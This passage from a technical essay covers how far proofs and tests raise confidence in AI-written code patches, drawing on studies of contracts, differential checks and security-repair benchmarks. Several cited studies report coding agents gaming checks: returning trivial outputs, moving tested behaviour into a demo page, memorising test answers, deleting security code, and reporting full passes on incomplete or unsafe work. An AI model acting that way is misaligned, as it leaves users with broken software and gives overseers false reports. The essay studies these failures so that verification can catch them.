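If the contract for max omits the clause that no element exceeds the result, it accepts both y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1 for x = [0, 1]. The full contract never accepts two different results for the same array, because an array cannot have two different largest values.

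*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses Dafny to check whether a routine's contract allows more than one output for the same input. The tool writes a method that calls the routine twice on equal inputs, and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the routine's contract in this proof, so the proof must fail if the contract allows more than one output. If the proof fails, the tool looks for direct evidence of a gap by making small changes to the routine, keeping the versions that Dafny still accepts, and running them until one gives a different output from the original.

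One of their examples is a routine that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. The tool replaced the body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original routine returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The contract was labelled strong in the benchmark it came from, but Silva and colleagues overturned that label and many others like it.

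A contract can correctly allow two outputs. If a routine returns the position of the largest element and two elements tie, either position may be fine. A contract that allows exactly one output may still require the wrong one. If someone reverses the comparison in max's contract, the contract requires the smallest element and still passes this check.

### What postconditions often leave out

Even the full contract for max above has a gap. A routine could set every element of the array to 0 and return 0. This satisfies the contract, since no element exceeds the result and some element equals it, but it destroys the caller's data. Dafny prevents this by default, because a method may change an existing array only if its contract permits it. If the prover has no such rule, the contract has to state that the array stays the same.

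Running time is another common omission, as the slow but verified AxDafny solutions showed.

Security requirements often concern a step that has no visible effect on the result. *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a tool for finding coding tasks whose descriptions and tests conflict, describes an agent that removed a call resetting the session identifier. A website uses this identifier to recognise a user between requests. Unless the site issues a new one at login, an attacker who tricks someone into logging in with an identifier the attacker already knows can use the account too. The task had asked for this defence, but the agent removed it and reported that all tests passed. A postcondition stating that a user with the right password ends up logged in would still hold without the reset.

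A patch can also break code in another module. Suppose a routine returns a list of customers, and its contract specifies which customers but not their order. The old code happened to return them alphabetically, and the billing module relies on that. A patch that returns them in another order satisfies the contract and breaks billing. Trying to verify the billing module would have exposed the missing requirement, but most calling code is unverified. Lahiri notes that work on formalising intent has so far focused on self-contained functions, while real software has side effects, concurrency and complicated dependencies.

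### How much a proof raises confidence

Suppose a code model proposes 100 patches, of which 60 are right. Of the 40 wrong ones, the contract excludes 30 and admits 10. If the prover accepts every patch that meets the contract, it accepts 70, and 60 of those are right, or about 86%. In general, if c is the share of proposed patches that are right and u is the share that are wrong but admitted, the share of accepted patches that are right is

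c / (c + u)

Here the proof raises the chance that a patch is right from 60% to 86%. That chance would stay at 60% if the contract excluded no wrong patches, and would rise to 100% if it excluded all of them.

This percentage depends on which model wrote the patch, unlike the validity of a proof. The table compares the example with two other cases. In one, a less capable model writes the patches, and the contract still accepts a quarter of the wrong ones. In the other, the original model writes them under a stronger contract.

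| | Right | Wrong but admitted | Wrong and excluded | Accepted patches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |
| Less capable model | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| Stronger contract | 60 | 2 | 38 | 97% |

A stronger contract can also reject right patches. If the new clause ruled out 30 of the 60 right patches, 30 of the 32 accepted patches would be right, or 94%, but the model would need more attempts to get a patch accepted. The prover can also fail to accept right patches because their proofs are difficult. If it accepted only half of the right patches in the original example but all 10 of the wrong ones, the share of accepted patches that are right would fall to 30 out of 40, or 75%. This could happen when wrong patches have easy proofs, as the wrong versions of max do.

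Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, come close to measuring the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Their system, VCG, uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write contracts, code and proofs in Dafny, then translates the Dafny into Rust. Of 1,080 fully verified programs for simple tasks, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) for LeetCode-style problems.

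If the hidden tests identified exactly the wrong programs, c / (c + u) would be between 85% and 89%. This estimate is rough. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a failure may come from the translation, the test setup or a resource limit instead of a weak contract. Hidden tests can also miss wrong programs, which would make the true figure lower.

A high pass rate on a benchmark may have little to do with the proofs. Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an earlier system that uses Dafny as an intermediate step in writing Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for the HumanEval benchmark, but about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checked that these programs would finish and would not read outside an array, but it did not prove that their answers were correct. The system nevertheless passed the benchmark's original tests in 92.6% of attempts, because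 the model was good at these tasks.

### Trying again until the prover accepts

If a patch fails, the model can propose another. Suppose each attempt is independent and has the same chances as before. The first accepted patch can be a right one on the first attempt, on the second after one rejection, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives

c + (1 − c − u)c + (1 − c − u)²c + … = c / (c + u)

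So the accepted patch is right 86% of the time, whether the model produces it on the first attempt or the tenth. More attempts only raise the chance that a patch is accepted, which in the example is 70% with one attempt, 91% with two and 97% with three.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in an experiment with tests. They generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task with each model, kept those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and ran a much larger set of tests on them. The solutions kept from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For some weaker models, even unlimited attempts could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the argument applies to any model and any imperfect check. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of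 false positives. This is true for the stated contract, but a patch can satisfy a partial contract and still violate the intent behind it.

When tasks differ in difficulty, further attempts can lower the share of accepted patches that are right. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks, on which each attempt has a 90% chance of producing a right patch and no chance of producing a wrong patch that the prover accepts. There are also 100 hard tasks, on which each attempt has a 5% chance of either. After one attempt per task, we expect the prover to have accepted 100 patches, 95 of them right. If the model keeps trying until every task has an accepted patch, we expect right patches for all 100 easy tasks but only 50 of the hard ones. The share falls from 95% to 75%, although the odds on each task stay the same.

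Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern on HumanEval, where models solved the easy tasks quickly and false positives accumulated on the hard ones. When they assumed that accepting a wrong solution does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they analysed. A project that lets a model retry should therefore record the number of attempts, since a patch accepted on the fiftieth attempt is probably for a hard task and should be reviewed more closely.

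### Training and searching for acceptance

Independent attempts don't change which kinds of patches a model tends to write, but training does. If training rewards passing the prover, a wrong patch that the contract admits earns the same reward as a right one. Suppose training turned all 30 of the excluded patches in the original example into wrong patches that the contract admits. The acceptance rate would rise from 70% to 100%, while the share of accepted patches that are right would fall from 86% to 60%.

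Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a similar problem. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with Dafny contracts, giving a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. But Tan inspected saved outputs and found that many of the verified programs were very short. One task's postcondition required only a non-negative result, so the model wrote a program that returned 0.

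The model had found a program that satisfied the contract without tampering with it, since the scoring script compared every precondition and postcondition with the original. In another task, the contract contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts this as a way around the exercise too, but the program is correct, so it would be a success for someone who wanted working code.

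Tan then used scores from Claude Opus 4.5 to filter out tasks with unfaithful or trivial contracts, and trained again. The held-out reward peaked at only 0.247. We can't attribute the whole difference to weak contracts, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new set drew on more sources. Tan's inspection covered only five tasks at each checkpoint, so it shows how the model exploited weak contracts but not how often.

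Training against a prover can improve patches. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the contracts fixed and gave partial credit for each proof obligation discharged. A program that passed only after weakening its contract scored less than a partial proof that left the contract intact. In one experiment, the model had to prove a small Python program that captured the behaviour requested in a real issue, and also patch the project itself. Training raised the share of held-out tasks with a full proof from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the share with a patch that passed the project's hidden tests from 59.6% to 72.5%.

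Part of that reward came from the project's tests, so the prover alone did not cause the improvement. In a second run without a separate model to help with proofs, the share of full proofs also rose, but the researchers found no clear upward trend in resolved issues.

A model can also adapt to a checker within a single task, without any training. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for another web framework. In six runs, the agents had no access to the 222 hidden tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not see the test code. Eleven of those runs scored 221 or 222.

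The tests had to run on a demonstration page, and in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs the agent put some or all of the tested behaviour in the page instead of the library. When the researchers disabled the library's column-resizing code in one case, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Another agent reported a finished set of components and 222 passed tests, but had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The experiment covered only 18 runs on one task, and four of the six Claude runs with access to the tests kept the library in use throughout. It used tests instead of proofs, but a partial contract has the same weakness, because an agent that sees only the checker's verdict learns nothing about requirements the contract omits.

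*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 30 larger tasks, such as writing a database or an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. In one extreme case, a "compiler" consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

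Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad. An agent may fail to combine two features because the task is hard, without exploiting anything. But for someone deciding whether to accept a patch, the cause matters less than the fact that a perfect score on the visible tests hid the failures.

### What a narrow contract is good for

The share of right patches weights all wrong patches equally, even if some do more harm than others. Suppose 5 of the 40 wrong patches in the original example would lose customers' money and the other 35 would misprint a report. A contract that excludes only those 5 prevents every loss of money, although it raises the share of right patches only from 60% to 63% (60 out of 95). A proof is particularly valuable for rare and expensive failures because it also covers untested inputs.

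A narrow contract is also often easier to get right. "No transfer changes the total amount of money in the bank" takes one line, and people who can't read code can check whether they agree with it. A complete description of the bank's software would be much longer and would probably contain mistakes. Lahiri argues that even a few formal requirements can be worthwhile guardrails when they address the points where people and models are most likely to misunderstand each other.

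Tests are also partial specifications. A test suite accepts every program that gives the expected answers on the listed inputs, whatever the program does on other inputs. So the fact that a contract is partial is no reason to go back to relying on tests alone.

Proofs and tests work well together, because using both leaves only the patches that each accepts. In Lahiri's example, a user confirms that the common elements of [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] are [2, 3]. That test rules out the routine that always returns an empty list, which the proof had accepted. Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a tool that generates such examples where a model's candidate programs disagree and asks the user which answers are right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

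Suppose the contract for max requires only that the result equal some element of the array, and we add a test that max of [3, 7, 5] is 7. A program that returns the first element satisfies the contract but fails the test. A program that returns 7 for that array and the first element of any other array satisfies both, but a code model is much less likely to write it by accident.

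## Using the old program to constrain the patch

A patch usually changes a small part of a program that people already rely on, and most of what that program does is right. The old code therefore contains a lot of information about intended behaviour that isn't written in any contract or test. A patch can easily break some of that behaviour. In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) cite research on major operating systems in which between 14.8% and 24.4% of fixes made after release were incorrect.

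We can require the patched program to match the old one only on inputs that the old one handles correctly. Requiring a match on every input would preserve the bug.

### Agreement outside the faulty inputs

Let B be the set of inputs that the precondition allows but on which the old program breaks its contract. For a routine that only returns a result, write old(x) and new(x) for the results before and after the patch. The patch has to meet two requirements:

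- For every permitted input outside B, new(x) = old(x).
- For every input in B, new(x) satisfies the postcondition.

If b is the old body, the formula P ∧ ¬wp(b, Q) describes B, so nobody has to describe B separately. The counterexample that prompted the repair belongs to B.

The solver checks each requirement by searching for a violation. For agreement outside B, it looks for values that satisfy

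P(x) and Q(x, old(x)) and new(x) ≠ old(x)

For the contract inside B, it looks for values that satisfy

P(x) and not Q(x, old(x)) and not Q(x, new(x))

If both answers are "unsat" and the new program always finishes, it satisfies the whole contract, because outside B it returns results that were already acceptable.

Suppose a routine should return the absolute value of an integer x, but its body just returns x. The contract has no precondition and requires only that the result is not negative. The old program fails on negative inputs, so B is x < 0.

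A code model first proposes a patch that always returns 0. This satisfies the contract for every x, so an ordinary proof succeeds. For the agreement check, the solver searches for a value with x ≥ 0 and 0 ≠ x, and finds x = 1. The old program correctly returns 1 for this input, but the patched one returns 0.

The model then proposes a patch that returns 0 for negative inputs and x for all others. Outside B the patch behaves like the old program, and inside B it returns 0, which is not negative. The solver returns "unsat" for both queries, but the patched program returns 0 for -3 when it should return 3.

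| Patched body | Contract | Agreement outside B | Result for -3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fails at x = -1 | Passes | -3 |
| Always return 0 | Passes | Fails at x = 1 | 0 |
| Return 0 if x is negative, otherwise x | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| Return -x if x is negative, otherwise x | Passes | Passes | 3 |

The contract alone allows any non-negative result for any input. Agreement narrows this to a single result for every x ≥ 0, so those inputs are completely specified without anyone having to write the specification. It adds nothing for negative inputs. For example, the old program returns -3 for the input -3, which the contract already rules out. Agreement can stop a repair from breaking what worked, but it does not determine what the repaired part should compute. To reject the third patch in the table, someone has to add a clause such as "the result is x or -x", or a test with the input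 -3.

The table assumes integers of unlimited size. With 32-bit integers, -x leaves the smallest integer unchanged, as Java's abs does. The solver would then refute the last patch at that value but still accept the patch that returns 0 for every negative input.

The check also depends on which results we compare. In the earlier customer list example, comparing the order of the customers would expose the patch that breaks billing. To catch the version of max that fills the array with zeros, we have to compare the array after the call as well as the return value. Some outputs should differ from run to run, such as the session identifiers that a website issues at login. For these, it is more useful to check whether each version issues a new identifier than whether the identifiers are equal.

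### More correct than before

Before code models existed, researchers had already asked how to tell whether a repair improves a program. *Modular and Verified Automatic Program Repair* (Logozzo and Ball, 2012) defines a "verified repair" as a change that removes bad executions while increasing the number of good ones. An execution is bad if it violates the property being checked, such as keeping array accesses in bounds, and good otherwise. Adding a precondition that no call can satisfy would not qualify, because it would remove every good execution along with the bad ones.

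The analyser cccheck, which checks .NET programs, implements this approach. It relies on abstract interpretation, which computes a safe overestimate of the values that variables can take. It generated verified repairs for more than 80% of its warnings about the .NET framework libraries. Because an overestimate can produce warnings about correct code, this figure is not the share of bugs it repaired.

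A verified repair is verified only for the chosen property. If the property is that the result is not negative, both wrong absolute-value patches turn every bad execution into a good one.

*Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) defines this comparison using a program's "competence domain", the set of inputs on which it satisfies its specification. A new program is more correct than an old one if its competence domain includes all of the old one's, and strictly more correct if it also includes other inputs. In our notation, the patch may remove inputs from B but may not add any.

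In one of their examples, x is a positive whole number and the specification requires a result of at least 3x². A program that returns 13x satisfies this for x up to 4, and one that returns 19x satisfies it for x up to 6. The second program is strictly more correct, although the two give different results on every input.

Differential assertion checking, which Lahiri, McMillan, Sharma and Hawblitzel introduced in 2013, puts a question of this kind to a prover. It looks for an input on which the old version passes its assertions and the new version fails one:

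P(x) and Q(x, old(x)) and not Q(x, new(x))

Comparing a patch with the old program is convenient for code with few written contracts. In the earlier read_u32 example, an ordinary prover reports the problem with short buffers after every patch until someone writes the missing precondition. A differential check doesn't report it because the old version fails on the same input. The programmer therefore sees only failures that the patch introduced.

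Relative correctness is a weaker requirement than agreement. The patch that always returns 0 is strictly more correct than the original absolute-value routine, since the competence domain grows from the non-negative integers to all integers. The better requirement depends on why the contract leaves some results open. If it leaves ties open on purpose, as in the earlier example of the largest element's position, agreement would reject a harmless change. But if the contract is partial because nobody finished writing it, agreement is the safer choice.

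Diallo and colleagues also recommend relative correctness for programs with several faults. A patch that removes one of two faults may still fail a test of full correctness, and a repair tool would then discard it despite the improvement. They suggest that a test should fail only if the old program gave a right answer and the new one gives a wrong one. They support this with analysis and a small worked example, not with an experiment on repair tools.

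### Proving that two versions agree

Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman proposed regression verification in 2005 to prove that two similar versions of a program are equivalent, with the old version serving as the specification. When both versions call an unchanged helper, the prover can treat the helper as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs. Loops are harder because the prover may need an invariant that relates the variables of one version to those of the other.

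Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three kinds of equivalence. Full equivalence requires both versions to finish on the same inputs and return the same results. Partial equivalence requires the same results on all inputs where the old version finishes. Conditional equivalence requires the same results only on inputs where the old version satisfies a chosen property.

A correct patch to the absolute-value routine cannot be fully or partially equivalent to the old code, because it has to change the results for negative inputs. It can be conditionally equivalent, meaning it agrees with the old code outside B. The unpatched program also passes that check, so the contract still has to be checked inside B.

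The paper's example is a routine called shrink, which should reduce both the width and the height of a box by 2. The old version reduces only the width. This bug causes no memory error or other fault that the prover checks for, so B is empty, and a comparison of the whole box rejects the correct fix because it produces a different height from the old version.

Their solution is to compare only what a caller uses. The caller usable_width reads the width and ignores the height, so a partial contract for the old routine can require a width reduced by 2 and leave the height unconstrained. A language model proposes the contract, and the checker ESBMC, with Z3 as its solver, answers two queries. It first checks that the old code satisfies the contract. Then it replaces the old code with any result that the contract allows, runs the new code on the same input, and checks that the widths agree. If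 the contract is wrong, the first query fails. If the contract is too weak about the width, the second query fails with a spurious counterexample, so neither mistake produces a false proof.

The proof establishes only partial correctness, so it would miss a patch that introduced an infinite loop. As implemented, old behaviour must satisfy a fixed list of safety conditions, including valid memory access and no overflow.

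Charalambous and colleagues tested the comparison on 272 pairs of C programs from the benchmark EqBench, which labels 125 of them non-equivalent. Among the pairs it decided, the comparison never wrongly proved two programs equivalent. It also found nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as equivalent. These results are good evidence that the checker is reliable, but they don't measure how often code models break old behaviour.

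### When the old behaviour should change

As in the shrink example, any partial contract makes B too small, because we calculate B from the contract. The patch must then preserve every wrong result that the contract allows.

Suppose a team merges the patch that returns 0 for negative inputs. That code becomes the old program, and B is empty because the code satisfies its contract everywhere. Someone later submits the correct patch, which returns -x for negative inputs. The solver applies the same check that accepted the bug and refutes this patch with x = -1, because the result has changed from 0 to 1.

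One remedy is to strengthen the contract until the wrong results count as failures, which puts those inputs back into B. Another is to state which inputs should behave differently, for example "only for x < 0", and require agreement on all others. That statement has to come from the issue or from a person, because the model that wrote the patch could list every input and leave the agreement check with nothing to compare.

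A new feature is meant to change some of a program's behaviour, but usually not all of it. If a shop starts accepting discount codes, an order without a code should cost what it did before, and a prover can check that without a specification of how the discounts work. Comparing the patch with the old program is most useful when the change should have no visible effect, such as tidying up code or making it faster. The two programs should then agree on every permitted input, so the old program serves as the complete specification.

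In other cases nobody knows whether the old behaviour was intended. The old program may list customers alphabetically because billing needs that order or because of how someone once wrote a loop. Rejecting the patch automatically would then be a mistake. The solver's counterexample shows an input for which the two programs give different results, and a person who knows the billing system can probably say which result is right without reading either program.

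### Security patches

In security repair, the stated property is often only that a crash or memory error is gone. A program that does nothing satisfies such a property, just as it passes ESBMC-AI's checks. The evidence is typically one input that triggers the error, often found by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. B contains every input that triggers the error, but the person repairing the program may know only that one.

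*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, an implementation of Ruby that compiles programs into simple instructions and runs them on a virtual machine. Method calls with 15 or more arguments have to pack them into an array. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left the arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read outside its memory.

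The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. A coding agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value is an array, which stops the reported crash. But if the first argument is an array, the check passes, and the virtual machine treats that array as the whole argument list and computes a wrong answer. A similar assignment to an array can still cause a memory error.

Requiring agreement with the old program favours the wrong patch here. When the first argument is an array, the old mruby gave wrong answers but did not crash, so a contract about memory errors places these inputs outside B. The agent's patch preserves those answers and the developers' patch changes them, so an agreement check would have flagged the developers' patch.

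More often, requiring the patch to agree with the old program would help. Shen and colleagues found that an agent had removed an overflow in nDPI, a tool that analyses network traffic, by deleting the block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Comparing the patched program with the old one on ordinary traffic would have revealed the loss at once. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHISLAND*, saw the same tendency in some of their repair agents, which quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early. Their system submits the first patch that passes its checks, so they ran the more reliable agents first.

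### After the crash has stopped

Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench to measure how many such patches are right. It contains 136 memory errors and other crashes in real C and C++ projects, all found by fuzzing and each paired with the developers' fix. A patch must compile and stop the original crash, and then it goes through ten minutes of further fuzzing. Finally, a debugger runs the patched program and the developers' fixed version on the same inputs and compares arguments, return values and local variables near the change. Because this differential testing compares the patch with the human fix instead of the old program, it avoids the mruby problem, but it works only after someone has repaired the bug.

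On a simpler subset of 113 crashes, a basic patch generator stopped about 60% of the crashes with each of several language models. Only 5–11% of the crashes had a patch that also passed the fuzzing and the comparison.

Security experts then reviewed the patches from one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Of its 73 patches that stopped the crash, 44 survived the extra fuzzing, and the experts judged only five of those correct. Differential testing accepted all five and rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches, but seven of the 12 patches it accepted were still wrong. The models are now old, and Meta presented the study as a baseline, not as a rigorous comparison.

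PatchBench, a much newer benchmark, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, chosen so that the correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. Shen and colleagues moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an earlier benchmark closely resembled the developers' fixes. They also corrected the human fixes used for comparison.

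The security check runs the patched program on other inputs that trigger the same error. The behaviour check runs it on harmless inputs to look for new memory errors, compares its output with that of the corrected human fix, and runs the project's own tests. A patch solves a task if it passes both checks. All the evidence comes from fuzzing and tests rather than proof.

| Agent | Original crash stopped | Passed security check | Passed behaviour check | Solved |
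|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 stopped the original crash almost as often as the best agents but solved far fewer tasks. Based on the first and third columns, at least 39% of its patches stopped the crash but failed the behaviour check, as did at least 26% of Codex's. Some of these patches broke something that used to work. Others kept a wrong result that the corrected fix had changed, as in mruby.

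The tasks are harder than average by design, so these rates don't represent the failure rate of security patches in general. But the comparison of outputs does catch real mistakes. Without it, the average share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 of Codex's patches that failed only that comparison, and every one was wrong. However, 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the underlying fault in place.

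A project waiting for its first fix has no corrected version to compare a patch with, so Shen and colleagues suggest using the vulnerable program instead. This amounts to testing whether the patched and vulnerable programs agree on a sample of inputs outside B. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this test cannot allow for behaviour that a correct patch changes on purpose.

Results on another set of vulnerabilities have improved quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* covers 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A 2025 agent correctly patched 33 of them, and about 62% of the patches it produced were correct. By early 2026, the best agents correctly patched about 45, and about 80% of their patches were correct.

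Some published success rates leave out that last distinction. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a patch as correct if it stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. By that standard, Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java vulnerabilities, but people reviewing the patches might accept fewer.

### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that repairs vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, report that the team contributed 72 security fixes over six months, some to projects of up to 4.5 million lines. The agent's tools include fuzzing, differential testing and SMT solvers. A separate language model compares the original and modified code for unintended changes in behaviour. In one example, this model judges whether a modified function is still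 equivalent to the original, and the agent revises its patch if it is not.

A language model's judgement that two functions are equivalent is not a proof, even in a system that also has a solver. Popa and Flynn do not report an equivalence proof for any of the 72 fixes, or the share of proposed patches that were wrong. Human researchers review every patch before submitting it, so the accepted fixes reflect the combined performance of the agent and its reviewers.

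CodeMender also annotated parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler inserts bounds checks. Attackers exploited a memory error in this library in 2023 to break into iPhones. A bounds check fits the agreement rule because the program runs as before, only slightly more slowly, unless an access falls outside its array, in which case the program stops before the access can do any damage. The checks also cover errors that nobody has found yet. Users may not want an image viewer to stop, but that is much better than letting an attacker take control.

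### Attacking the patched program

The fuzzing in these benchmarks starts from an error in the old program. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) also searches the patched program. One agent writes an exploit, a second repairs the program, and the first then looks for a different exploit for the same weakness in the repaired version. The patch must then block each new exploit that works. In 41% of runs on 101 known C, C++ and Java vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a second exploit after the patch had blocked the first.

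Repairing against these extra exploits produced better patches. They blocked 84.7% of a separate set of exploits that the developers' fixes had blocked, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code. They also blocked 62.5% of a set of exploits that still worked after the developers' fixes, compared with 42.1% for Claude Code.

The method resembles repair from a solver's counterexamples, but its search for exploits is incomplete. If the attacking agent finds nothing, an exploit may still exist, as when a solver returns "unknown" rather than "unsat". The exploits come from running real programs, and the checks for broken behaviour cover only the behaviour that the available tests exercise.

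One case shows how a human fix can also be a bad reference. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen directory. An archive entry named ../escape.txt could escape from that directory and write a file somewhere else. In 2016, the developers added a check that the full path of each file starts with the path of the directory. Suppose the directory is

/tmp/x/target

and an archive contains an entry that leads to

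/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f

The second path starts with the same characters as the first, so the check passes and the file ends up in a different directory. The developers fixed this in 2025 by comparing against the directory's path with a trailing slash.

A patch that copied the 2016 fix would have matched the developers' version on every input and still been vulnerable. A formal proof would not have helped if its contract had used the same comparison. A contract such as "every file's path starts with the directory's path" seems to state what the developers wanted, but the 2016 code satisfies it.

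## Letting a model write the missing contract

Most projects have no formal contracts, so one proposal is to have a language model write them from the issue. Lahiri calls this intent formalization, which means turning informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. These range from a few tests, through assertions and full contracts, to complete descriptions in a special-purpose language that a compiler turns into code.

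Lahiri argues that code models now produce code faster than people can review it, and that many users accept it without reading it. With a contract, a machine can check the code instead, and the models that write code can also write contracts. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight. The 3DGen system has turned written descriptions of 20 network formats into formal ones, from which a compiler produced verified parsers.

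Lahiri's main example is a request to "remove duplicates" from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Suppose the user wants the second result, but the model writes a contract that requires the first, then a patch that meets that contract. The prover accepts the patch, and the proof is valid, but the user gets the wrong list.

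Lahiri also gives a contract for the second reading. It requires that a number be in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4] but still allows [4, 3, 1] and even [1, 1, 3, 4], because the contract doesn't restrict order or repetition in the result.

### When patch and contract share a mistake

One remedy is to have one model write the contract and another write the code, but this helps only if they read the request independently. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on the numeric entry requirements of clinical trials. One model wrote the requirements as a Dafny predicate, a second wrote a method that applied them, and Dafny checked that the two always gave the same answer.

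When both models worked from the same list of extracted facts, verification succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. It succeeded for only 54 of 91 when each model read the original text, with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles. In most of the other cases, the two readings contained contradictory limits. The prompts may explain some of this disagreement, since one asked for a literal reading and the other for limits that the text only implied. A newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on 34% of the documents.

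In one case, the second model's method called the first model's predicate. Dafny then compared the predicate with itself, so the proof succeeded without a second interpretation of the text.

If two independent readings differ, one of them is wrong or the text is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake twice. According to *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), Mistral Large left out the same condition about partial approvals in both JavaScript and TLA+, a language for specifying systems. This suggests that it misunderstood the system and didn't just struggle with the notation.

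The existing code can also mislead a model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models descriptions of programming problems, each with a C program, and asked for contracts. They did not tell the models that 903 of the programs were wrong. For those programs, a contract that followed the description should have made the proof fail.

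| Model | Contracts faithful to the description | Wrong programs that verified | Contract copied the fault | Contract too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 219 | 69 | 36 | 33 |

Each model wrote a faithful contract for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. When a wrong program passed verification, it was more often because the model had copied the fault into the contract than because the contract was too weak to exclude it. These labels are approximate because the researchers assigned them with an automatic test that agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The researchers also ran the models with reasoning turned off.

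Proofs rarely succeeded, even for correct programs. With the same kind of prompt, 18.5% of proof attempts succeeded on correct programs and 6.8% on wrong ones. If half of all programs were correct, a successful proof would raise the chance that a program is correct to about 73%.

Fewer correct programs verified when the code was hidden from the models. The share was 9% when the models had only the description and the function's signature, and 23% when they had only the code. One problem's description defined the number of cells in a growing diamond shape step by step. Given both the description and the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a step-by-step contract, and the prover could not complete the necessary induction. Given only the code, it copied the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. That proof shows only that the code returns the value of its own formula,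 so it would also succeed if the formula were wrong.

Wang and colleagues then had the models work out the pre- and postconditions from the description before seeing the code. The number of faithful contracts for wrong programs barely changed, rising from 676 to 680 across the three models. Adding rounds of revision, with feedback from the prover and a model acting as judge, raised it to 799, or 29% of attempts.

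### Vacuity

The prover takes the contract as given, so the contract must be checked separately. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of min_sublist, a routine that takes a non-empty collection of lists and returns a shortest one. For S = {[1, 2], [3]}, the answer is [3]. The contract the model wrote requires the result to be as short as the shortest list in S but doesn't require it to be in S, so it also allows [9]. Because the code was correct, Verus accepted it, and that result did not reveal the missing requirement.

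The simplest check is for vacuity, meaning a precondition that is never true or a postcondition that is always true. The contract for min_sublist passes because it permits the input S and rules out [1, 2] as the answer. A contract can pass a vacuity check and still require too little.

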